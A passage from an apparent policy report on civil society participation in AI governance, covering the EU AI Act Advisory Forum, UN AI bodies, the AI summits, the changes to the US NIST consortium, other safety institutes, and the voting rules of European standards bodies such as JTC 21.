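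The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which coordinated the April letter, also won a seat. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 registered non-profits among the forum's members, or 21 per cent. ECNL treats these as the groups that work for rights and the public interest, but legal form is only a rough guide because trade associations often register as non-profits too.

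The 36 seats alone do not prove that the Commission broke Article 67. An even split of the 174 seats would give 87 to non-commercial members, so universities, research institutes and similar bodies would have to fill the other 51. The Forum's balance therefore depends largely on the academics. Some study discrimination or workplace surveillance and others develop AI with industry partners, but the article counts them all as academia. A designer who wants to guarantee affected people a voice should explicitly reserve seats for them, because 36 votes cannot pass or block a decision that needs a simple majority of 174.

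Article 67 gives permanent seats to the EU agencies for fundamental rights (FRA) and cybersecurity (ENISA) and to the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission has to consult the Forum before it requests a standard, so CEN and CENELEC can help advise on work they will be asked to do. The Forum needs their knowledge of what a committee can deliver and how long it takes. But no civil society organisation has a permanent seat from which to respond to them. Even ANEC, which has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, would have to apply for membership.

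Public criticism did not keep the April signatories out. ECNL got its seat less than five weeks after publishing the letter, and another signatory, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), now supplies one of the co-chairs. This is only weak evidence that the Commission tolerates criticism, because it had probably chosen most of the members before the letter arrived. The renewal of seats in 2028 will be a better test.

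### Decisions taken before the Forum existed

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, almost two years before the Forum's first meeting. In that time the Commission settled many of the questions the Forum could have advised on. It published guidelines on prohibited AI practices and on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, and guidelines for providers of general-purpose models that July. Both of its requests for AI standards also predated the Forum, so the duty to consult the Forum on such requests affected neither.

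Work on the guidelines for high-risk systems was also under way without the Forum. These guidelines help companies and regulators decide whether a system, such as one used in recruitment or education, falls under the Act's strictest duties. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for them, according to Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026). ECNL lists them, along with guidelines on the prohibitions, among the early 2026 work that lacked structured input from outside groups. A voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content was also complete by the time the Commission presented the newly appointed Forum to the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Board reviewed the code's final version at the same meeting, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

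The April signatories welcomed the ad hoc consultations that the Commission had held with public interest groups, but they lacked a regular meeting where they could hear what companies were asking for and reply. For example, ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that when the Commission sought views on the AI Omnibus, the package of amendments to the Act, it held "Reality Checks" with a small group made up mostly of industry representatives. A disability organisation would not have learned from a written consultation what those companies said.

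### What the Forum has done since June 2026

The Forum first met online on 19 June 2026. In July, ECNL said that the rules of procedure and the choice of co-chairs had not yet been decided. It also said it had sent the Commission recommendations for the rules on behalf of human rights groups and researchers.

Members settled both matters at their November meeting. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the co-chairs are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe for the non-commercial side and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, for the commercial side. The posts are valuable because the full Forum is too large for much discussion and the law requires only two meetings a year. If each of the 174 members spoke for two minutes, the speeches would take almost six hours. The co-chairs can speak for the Forum between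 meetings. Uuk reports that the Forum's leaders were already discussing cooperation with the AI Board two days after the election.

The Commission announced that the members had adopted rules of procedure, but its announcement does not describe the voting system. The 2016 rules show what a member might expect. Under those rules, an expert group adopts its procedure by simple majority, on a proposal from the Commission and with the Commission's agreement. The group tries to reach consensus on its opinions and otherwise decides by simple majority. Members who vote against an opinion or abstain can have their reasons annexed to it. This right matters to a minority of 36 because everyone who reads the opinion can also see their objection. An organisation that joins the Forum may want to check whether the November rules kept it.

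The Commission mentions no formal opinion from the Forum in its account of the November meeting. The AI Office presented topics on which it might want advice, and members split into small groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots designed as friends or partners) or AI agents, then reported back to the full meeting. This is a slow start, but the Forum's leadership was newly elected and it could hardly have produced much more.

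Article 67 imposes a bigger limit. The Forum prepares opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission" and has no express right to choose its own subject. The Scientific Panel's job includes alerting the AI Office to emerging risks, so its individual experts have more room to raise an unwelcome subject than the Forum's organisations do. To make up for this, the Forum can set up sub-groups without waiting for a request. It must also publish an annual report, in which members could list the questions they wanted to answer but were not asked.

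### United Nations bodies

Three UN bodies on AI met in Geneva in July 2026, and each selects its participants differently. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

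This procedure separates nomination from appointment, so a government that dislikes a candidate has to persuade the Secretary-General or win a vote in the Assembly. In the Commission's procedure, one institution controls both steps. In a joint letter published by ARTICLE 19 (2025), a freedom of expression organisation, civil society groups objected to the "government-centric approach" to the Panel's membership in an early draft of the resolution. They wanted safeguards against both corporate capture and domination by states. Members of another coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, asked the UN to exclude industry-backed people, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. That would be stricter than the EU's rule, which requires independence only from AI providers.

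Personal appointment has put at least one prominent critic of technology companies in a leading position. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chairs the Panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But organizers of other meetings choose which co-chair to invite. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in 2026, it heard from technology executives and Bengio but nobody from civil society. IPS Journal points out that it could have invited Ressa too.

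The Global Dialogue is open to far more people because it is a conference and not a committee. Before the Dialogue met, Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights organisation, published a letter asking the co-chairs to treat civil society's participation as a procedural principle. It argued that seemingly non-technical perspectives keep discussions grounded in people's needs and rights. In Geneva, the organisers held a multistakeholder plenary within the segment for governments. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a keynote there on 7 July for the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of internet rights groups, which has published the speech and gives the session's title as "Dialogue of Dialogues" (APC, 2026). A keynote in the governments' segment is a better position than a side event, but on the four levels of influence it still counts only as being heard.

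The third body, the AI for Good Global Commission, caused the most anger. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, launched it in early July. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes it as an attempt to connect executives who build advanced AI with political leaders. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chair it. InfoCom's *Η ITU εγκαινιάζει παγκόσμια επιτροπή για την υπεύθυνη ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026), a Greek report, reports more than 40 founding members, including the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and ZTE.

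*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that civil society and academic voices were missing from this group. On 9 July, more than 45 organisations and experts asked the ITU for strong representation of both, according to *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (ECNL, 2026). Their open letter (ECNL, 2026) refers more cautiously to civil society's "limited presence", which it contrasts with the ITU's record of more than two decades of promoting inclusive governance.

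The new AI for Good Global Commission announces on its website that "New Commissioners are set to join" and that they will broaden the range of stakeholder perspectives, but this does not commit the ITU to appointing anyone from civil society. The website's description of the membership has also varied. One version lists civil society among the groups whose leaders the body brings together, while another mentions only government, business and international institutions.

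The ITU could reply that the body makes no rules. Its members meet once a year to agree on priorities and practical initiatives. The body follows the model of an earlier commission on broadband access, which for fifteen years relied on recommendations and advocacy. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, also sees a chance for the body's African policymakers to agree on shared priorities and so influence its agenda. Africa has more policymakers in the body than any other region, with Kagame as co-chair, the African Union's infrastructure commissioner, and ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo.

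But ministers do not always speak for the people affected by their governments' systems. The body's first theme is trust in AI, and InfoCom reports that it will consider accountability, human autonomy and the right level of intervention. Companies and governments have a stake in all three. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety researcher at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that organisations working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI.

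The ITU introduced charges for its 2026 AI for Good summit but let civil society delegations in free. Attending did not guarantee a group any say in the commission that met there. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, responded by organising its own summit.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits have the weakest rules of all. No treaty or secretariat governs them, and each host government decides the agenda and the guest list. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares the summits held so far. Two of the organisations behind the work are the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as human rights groups. They also ran a side event at the latest summit, so they write as participants with a stake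 in better access.

The agenda has changed with the host. The meetings at Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025 covered the risks of the most advanced models, safety research and networks, and AI in the public interest. India, the host in February 2026, shifted the emphasis to access to AI infrastructure, local innovation and national sovereignty. It was the first host from what Hickok and colleagues call the Global Majority. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have suffered economic marginalisation. They observe that frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence without most of these countries.

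Attendance has widened over the same period. Bletchley had little civil society participation. Paris had a multistakeholder steering committee and working groups, but their effect varied and the organisers restricted access to the main summit. For New Delhi, the Indian government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand, put civil society sessions on the main programme and admitted the general public. A side event run by Hickok and colleagues drew more than 400 people on its own. But the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

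More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration. According to Hickok and colleagues, it fails to address human rights and has no way of checking whether governments keep their voluntary commitments. They also find that none of the summits connected the outside discussions to the governments' negotiations. The working groups in New Delhi published their results, but no procedure required the negotiators to consider them. Without a rule on sharing drafts, a group can see a declaration before governments sign it only if a friendly delegation shows it the text. Well-connected organisations from rich countries are the most likely to have such a contact.

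### Open summits and private negotiation

Hickok and colleagues make some uncontroversial proposals, such as a permanent coordinating body, a multiyear timetable, and a public record of what became of earlier promises. They also want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together and outside groups help to set the agenda. Governments have reasons to resist this. Ministers can't easily explore possible concessions in front of campaigners and lobbyists. Talks about military uses of AI or weaknesses in particular models may involve secrets. Governments, unlike the other participants, also have to answer to voters for what they sign.

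Agreement on a final text is also already hard to reach, and adding dozens of organisations with their own demands would probably not make it easier. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among the UN's 193 member states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, although nothing suggests that civil society's role there was the reason.

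These arguments justify a private final round between governments, but not everything that hosts have done. Nobody was negotiating during the prime minister's speech in New Delhi, and company executives were in the hall. If governments need to be alone, companies should be kept out too, since they have more to gain from a weak declaration than most campaigners have from a strong one.

Governments can negotiate in private and still publish the draft beforehand. They negotiated and adopted the UN resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but civil society groups had the first draft four months before its adoption and could object to specific paragraphs on membership. A summit host could similarly publish a draft several weeks ahead and accept written comments before private negotiations begin. Companies would comment too, and they have more staff to do it. But they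 are also the most likely to see an unpublished draft, so publication should still help the smaller groups more.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It was confirmed as host only in New Delhi, which left outside groups about a year to raise money and plan. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host and will hold the 2028 summit, but Hickok and colleagues describe this as unconfirmed. They expect fewer participants from the Global Majority in Geneva unless someone makes a special effort to bring them. In October 2026 the same project published an open letter on human rights in AI governance, which 80 organisations and experts endorsed, according to APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter* (2026). For a small organisation with money for one journey, the most useful question for the Swiss organisers is when they will release a draft declaration and who may comment on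 it. If they have no date, the organisation may do better to spend the money on meetings with its own government before the delegation leaves for Geneva.

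## Contributing to the work of safety institutes

Officials decide what a safety institute's staff test and publish. Outside groups can take part by signing an agreement, applying for a grant or selling a service, but none of these gives them a vote. A group gains influence when the staff adopt its test or act on its findings. Its independence depends largely on the terms it has signed, so the clauses on publication and termination deserve at least as much attention as the money.

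### Four ways to contribute

The American institute has worked with outsiders mainly through a consortium. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. Under the law on these agreements, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay its partners. It can also keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. Members therefore cover their own costs and may not be free to publish everything the group learns. They do get to talk with government scientists and sometimes see a draft early.

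A research grant pays for a project that the researcher has proposed. Universities usually insist on the freedom to publish, and a charity can ask for the same term. The funder can still influence the research by choosing the subjects and applicants, and later by deciding whether to renew the grant. Grants therefore protect researchers who report findings the funder dislikes better than those who want to study subjects it dislikes.

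Under an evaluation contract, the institute buys work it has specified, such as a set of test questions, and usually owns the results. It may have good reason to keep them secret, since some tests become less useful or even dangerous once they are public. Contractors are paid, but they have the least freedom of any contributors to discuss their work.

Civil society groups can comment on draft guidance without signing an agreement. In July 2024, for example, the American institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. It published a second draft in January 2025, so commenters could compare the two versions. Commenters keep their independence, but they contribute after the staff have chosen the subject and structure.

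A patients' organisation might have evidence that chatbots give worse medical advice in Spanish than in English. As a commenter, it can send this evidence to the institute and to newspapers on the same day. As a consortium member, it could try to persuade a task group to build a test in both languages. That would do more good if it succeeded, but if the group refused, the organisation might need permission to tell anyone. With a grant, it could run the study itself, provided the funder still considered language gaps part of its mission. With a contract, it would measure whatever the institute ordered. It is safest for the organisation to publish its evidence before signing any agreement, because no agreement can make the evidence secret again.

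### The American consortium as NIST founded it

NIST, the federal standards agency, formed the consortium in early 2024 to support its new AI Safety Institute. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in 75 days and had admitted more than 200 organisations by 8 February. Their task was to help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI, in support of "safe and trustworthy" systems.

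The first member list, which NIST (2024) published that month, has about 220 names. By a rough count, close to two-thirds were companies or business associations. Most of the rest were universities and other non-profit groups, in about equal numbers. Non-profits other than universities made up a little under a fifth of the list, similar to the 21 per cent that ECNL counted in the EU's Advisory Forum.

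Some of these non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, test or study advanced models. Others were civil rights, privacy and labour groups, including the Leadership Conference Education Fund, the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and, as a provisional member, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, an arm of the main American trade union federation.

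NIST published a page of members' statements on joining the project. In one, Adobe said it was "honored" to take part and that AI systems had to earn trust.

NIST also promised that the work would be "open and transparent". But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since its creation. This began under the administration that founded the consortium, so the change of government can't explain it. Without these records, outsiders can't tell how much the civil rights groups achieved in their first year, or exactly how much influence they later lost.

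### The change of mission

The new administration revised the members' terms before it renamed any organization. In March 2025, WIRED reported that a revised agreement no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills NIST expected of members, and that it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A month later, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) described President Trump's directive against such bias as beginning to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

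In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department announced the change and the new mission in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, and its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If a privacy group that campaigns for stricter AI law in Europe worked with CAISI, it would therefore be helping an agency whose job includes opposing that law.

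The centre's priorities moved further from those of the civil rights groups. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of AI across the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not include discrimination, privacy or working conditions.

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and redirected it towards measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members didn't have to reapply but did have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. An executive order has since directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the October 2026 version of its call for members, NIST still asks for expertise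 in governance and explainability, but no longer lists safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI or fairness, which were all on the original list.

### What members can now say

The amendment also restricts what members say about the consortium. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, last updated in July 2026, NIST gives members one approved paragraph, tells them to make no further public statements, and warns that it will take "appropriate action" against any member that goes beyond it. Members may repost NIST's own announcements. Members planning to publish an opinion piece should send the draft to the consortium's staff, who will have the public affairs office review and clear it.

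Some of this is reasonable. Without limits, a software company could advertise its membership as a government seal of approval, and the approved paragraph includes a disclaimer that NIST endorses no product. But the rule doesn't distinguish advertising from criticism. NIST also leaves it unclear whether members need clearance for an article on AI policy that never mentions the consortium. A group whose main work is commenting on government policy should get a written answer before it signs, because if clearance is required, it would need NIST's approval to publish criticism of NIST.

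The agreement must name everyone who contributes, even people who help only informally or briefly. New team members can't take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment that names them. A company with a legal department can manage this easily, but a small charity that relies on volunteers may struggle.

### Who stayed, and what the consortium does

Before the change, NIST put the membership at more than 280 organisations. The list it updated on 20 October 2026 has about 190 entries. EPIC, UnidosUS, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, the AFL-CIO institute and the research organisation Data & Society are not on it, and no other trade union body has taken the AFL-CIO's place.

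NIST gives no reason for the missing names. Some organisations may have refused the amendment or let their agreements lapse, and others may still be negotiating. Stanford, Princeton, Hugging Face and Bank of America are also missing, so the list doesn't show that NIST removed its critics. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI remain. Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum, which were not on the 2024 list, are now members, as are the defence companies Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX.

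NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026, with six task groups. Five cover draft standards for testing, the annotation of AI risks, evaluation methods, documentation templates, and chemical and biological security. The sixth has "bias" in its title but is meant to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. By October the consortium also had a Task Group 8, on what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. Its members gave feedback on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which NIST and two security agencies then published, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

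That is the best public evidence that membership still brings influence, although it doesn't show which practices the members changed. After the centre changed its name, a writer in Tech Policy Press found it hard to imagine any future collaboration succeeding, given industry's dominance and the administration's disregard for academia and civil society. This was too pessimistic about the consortium as a whole. A researcher who studies the control of AI agents may find it more useful now than in 2024, but it is far less useful to a group concerned with hiring software, because no task group deals with that subject.

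NIST could fairly reply that a public agency should follow the elected government, and that 280 private organisations had no mandate to hold it to the previous government's policy. This is a good argument for letting the government change the mission, but not for making members clear their opinions with the agency, because voters also need to hear from experts who disagree with the government. Designers of such a body who expect changes of government should therefore focus on protecting members' freedom to publish and to leave with their own work, which is easier to defend than a permanent mission.

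The centre's staff have come under similar pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Chris Fall was still its director in May. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Outside contributors are now less likely to see that research published, whatever their own agreements allow.

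### The British institute's partners

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and relies more on grants and contracts than on a large consortium. In October 2024 it began offering grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, and the government named deepfakes and misinformation among the risks it wanted to address. Four months later the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and, as Fortune (2025) reported, said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation through AI. Days earlier, according to Fortune, the government had cited national security among its reasons for refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. Researchers with misinformation grants could presumably finish their projects but had little reason to expect further funding.

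Britain narrowed its institute's mission without asking its partners to sign anything. Grant holders had no more say in the decision than the American consortium's members, but they lost less because their agreements covered one project each and didn't tie them to a common public position.

Companies have also become co-funders. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. An applicant who studies Anthropic's models should ask whether any backer sees proposals, helps select them or reads results before publication.

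The institute decides what to publish about its own tests. In May 2024 it reported results for five models without naming them, so readers learned something about the general state of the technology but not which product had done badly. Later that year it published the results of joint tests with the American institute and named the models, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Contractors who help with such tests can't count on the results being published, with or without model names, unless their contract provides for it.

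The least restrictive way to contribute is through software. The UK AI Safety Institute released Inspect, its tool for running evaluations, as open source in 2024, and outsiders can submit tests to a public collection that works with it. Contributors need programming skills but not a grant or a confidentiality agreement. A tenants' association that wants to test a landlord's screening software would therefore probably need a university partner.

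### Reaching the international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has only governments as members. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its present name in December 2025. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Non-governmental groups can't join, so they depend on invitations to particular sessions or on a national institute that shares their work with the other members.

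Working through a national institute is the more promising option. In 2025, for example, the network's members tested the safeguards of language models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Such tests need native speakers who can judge whether an answer is harmful or just badly translated, and a local organisation may have better ones than the institute. Its contribution would shape the method even if it never attended a meeting. But the network's members would still decide which languages to test and what to publish.

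This route is closed to many groups because their countries have no institute in the network. Kenya was the only African founding member. An article for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, published after the UN's Geneva meetings in July 2026, argues that a handful of countries develop evaluation methods that don't always capture how AI performs elsewhere. It recommends a federation of institutes with regional networks and cites the Smart Africa AI Council as a start. It also notes that some institutes are independent research organisations or partnerships with universities. If the federation admitted these, non-profits would be direct members for the first time, though probably not consumer groups or unions, which rarely run laboratories.

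### Testing with the company's permission

Anyone with an account can test a released chatbot within the company's terms of use. Testing a model before release, or with some of its safeguards removed, normally requires the developer's cooperation. Even the US government has relied on agreements for such access. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let government evaluators examine models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers had often supplied models with reduced safeguards.

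A non-profit has much less bargaining power than a government. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It was therefore fairly independent of OpenAI financially, but it depended on the company for access and for approval to publish.

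The company has legitimate interests, since a report could reveal trade secrets or teach criminals how to defeat a safeguard. But a right to approve the whole text goes much further than those interests require. A fairer clause would give the company, say, 21 days to identify confidential or dangerous passages and correct factual errors, and would leave the conclusions to the evaluator. Once that period ends, the evaluator could publish the report and state how many passages it had removed at the company's request. Without a deadline, a company can delay a critical report until customers have moved on to the next model.

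Outside reviews can lead to improvements even when they depend on a company's permission. In October 2026, METR reported gaps that outside reviewers had found in OpenAI's internal oversight of its AI agents, and OpenAI has since strengthened that oversight. But a company with more to hide could have refused to let the reviewers in.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select. The Federation, a member of the NIST consortium, proposes an independent clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding. If the clearinghouse also assigned the evaluators, companies could no longer reward lenient ones with further contracts. It would still need companies to give it access to their models,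 and only a legal duty could guarantee access to unreleased ones.

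## Balancing interests and setting the voting rule

Staff make the decisions in safety institutes, so outside groups have no vote there. Standards committees and advisory forums decide by agreement or by vote, and whether one interest can control the outcome depends on how seats are divided among interests and how many members must agree. Designers have to set both together, because even with balanced membership, a bare majority of active members could ignore the rest if the voting rule allows it, and a strict voting rule doesn't help if company consultants hold the seats meant for independents.

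### Counting the members of JTC 21

No public list gives the employers of JTC 21's experts, so outsiders have to estimate the committee's composition. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whose colleagues said so. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, 13 for civil society organisations and 29 elsewhere. Companies and consultancies together accounted for 78 people, or 55 per cent.

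The questionnaire that the Commission cites points the other way, with civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together making up more than half. The word "independents" may matter a great deal here, as the campaigners' own sample shows when the 24 consultants change sides:

| Where the 24 consultants go | Companies' side | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| With the companies | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
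| With the independents | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

It would not even take all 24. Moving seven consultants gives everyone else 72 of the 143 seats, which is a majority.

This is only an illustration, and it doesn't prove that the questionnaire counted consultants as independents. The two counts were also made at different times. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent on 8 January, officials wrote that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though they had no official figures. The questionnaire began on 14 March. The membership could have changed in between, but probably not by enough to reverse the majority. If business had 110 of 200 experts in January, at least 21 people from outside business, and nobody from business, would have had to join for business to be outnumbered.

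The samples differ too. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory had found at most about 70 per cent of them. The group concedes that it could not confirm every membership, but sees no reason to assume that some kinds of members are more likely than others to advertise theirs online. That seems too confident, because a consultant has a commercial reason to mention the committee on LinkedIn and a ministry official has much less reason to do so.

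The questionnaire has a similar weakness, because the Commission gives neither the number of replies nor the response rate. Suppose again that 110 of 200 experts come from business. If 40 per cent of them and 60 per cent of the others answer a survey on diversity, 44 replies will come from business and 54 from elsewhere. People from outside business would then make up 55 per cent of respondents, although they hold only 45 per cent of the seats.

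It is most useful to classify participants by who pays for their time in the meeting. A consultant working for a software company then counts as business, and one working for a patients' association does not. When some clients are unknown, it is more honest to publish business's share as a range. On the campaigners' figures, business made up between 38 and 55 per cent of the sample, and the consultants could narrow that range by naming their clients.

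Headcounts also don't show how much each member does. An officer on one national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Having so few writers may help a determined critic, since one good drafter could be a fifth of the writing group. Civil society participants in JTC 21 told the campaigners that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. But large companies can more easily pay someone to help write the standards. The campaigners identified four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM in JTC 21, while most European companies in the sample had one representative each.

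### Consensus and who declares it

JTC 21's working groups normally decide by consensus instead of voting. Consensus means that there is no sustained opposition from an important interest, and the groups must try to reconcile conflicting arguments. Under this definition, one expert who dislikes a clause can't block it, but a whole interest that keeps objecting should be able to, whatever its size.

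The convenor, who chairs the working group, has to judge which interests are important and whether their opposition is sustained. A convenor who sees one objector and twenty silent experts may record consensus. If the objector is the only person who speaks for workers, the definition of consensus gives her good grounds to contest that decision, but she has to know the definition and keep objecting at later meetings.

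The number of experts who support a position still influences the convenor's judgement. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries raised their hands with very similar opinions, which looked like broad agreement until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer federation BEUC, also saw an expert defend a comment from another country that came from the expert's own company. The first account is anonymous and neither gives a date or a clause, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

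A simple rule would largely prevent an organisation from gaining extra weight in a consensus decision by having several experts in the room. Before the convenor tests for consensus, experts would state who employs them or pays them for the work, and those with the same employer or client would count as one voice. Each could still contribute technical arguments. Members who rely on a consultant's support would also learn who the consultant works for.

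### The national vote

Experts agree on a draft by consensus, and national standards organisations then vote on it. Under the Internal Regulations that CEN and CENELEC share, at least 55 per cent of the members voting must favour a European standard in a weighted vote, and their countries must contain at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions are not counted. Governments in the EU's Council use the same percentages for most laws.

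For the AI Act standards, only votes by members from the European Economic Area count. Liechtenstein has no member in CEN or CENELEC, so that leaves 29 countries with about 456 million people. If all of them vote, a draft needs votes in favor from 16 countries that together have about 296 million people.

If Germany, with 84 million people, and France, with 69 million, vote against a draft that the other 27 countries support, the supporting countries represent 303 million people, or 66.4 per cent of the total, and the draft passes. If the Netherlands, with 18 million, also votes against it, the supporters' share drops to 285 million, or 62.5 per cent, and the draft fails even though 26 countries voted for it and only 3 against.

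An abstention can have the same effect. If the Netherlands supports the draft but Italy abstains, Italy's 59 million people drop out of the total. The supporters then represent 244 million of 397 million people, or 61.5 per cent, and Germany and France defeat the draft on their own. Small countries can also block a draft through the other threshold. The 14 least populous of the 29 have only about 9 per cent of the population, but if they all vote against, the draft gets only 15 of the 16 votes it needs.

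Which countries take part therefore matters. In a count of all 34 members, including the United Kingdom and Turkey, Germany, France and the Netherlands would represent only about 27 per cent of the population and could not block approval. CEN's 2025 report to the Commission on how it applies the Standardisation Regulation says it has checked approval on both counts for requests launched since July 2023. The restriction to European Economic Area members is meant to keep organisations outside the single market from deciding what supports EU law.

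A consumer association can use this arithmetic to decide where to focus its effort. Persuading a large country's mirror committee to abstain may be worth more than winning a small country's vote. The association also has to consider timing, because CEN and CENELEC's accelerated procedure can skip the formal vote, and the vote at public enquiry may then be the last.

Companies can make the same calculation. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said that if he were a large company he would send his best people to Germany and France and "then echo everywhere". Those two countries have about a third of the population counted in the vote, just short of a blocking share. A company with offices in several countries can join a committee in each, which a local tenants' group usually can't do.

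Critics also find it hard to win over the large countries' committees. In France's, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 4 per cent of members came from civil society and 18 per cent were academics and researchers. The British committee had two civil society members out of 89. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. Kroet, in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gives the corporate shares as 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in Britain and 58 per cent in the Netherlands. These committees publish their membership, so the figures are more reliable than those for JTC 21, although three countries may not be typical.

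The campaigners found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. This gives Microsoft influence over how firmly those delegations argue and which compromises they explore first. It gives the company no extra votes, because heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed on.

### What Annex III organisations can do without a vote

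ANEC, ETUC, ECOS and SBS can join committees and working groups and propose new work. They also attend the general sessions of CEN's Technical Board, which manages the standards programme, and receive the board's documents. They cannot attend its members-only sessions, but they receive a compilation of the decisions.

This access is broad, but the organisations can't all use it equally, and a working group seat has no effect on the draft if nobody fills it. CEN lists 236 of its technical and governing bodies that ECOS had access to and took part in where relevant in 2025, compared with 215 for ANEC, 212 for SBS and only 58 for ETUC.

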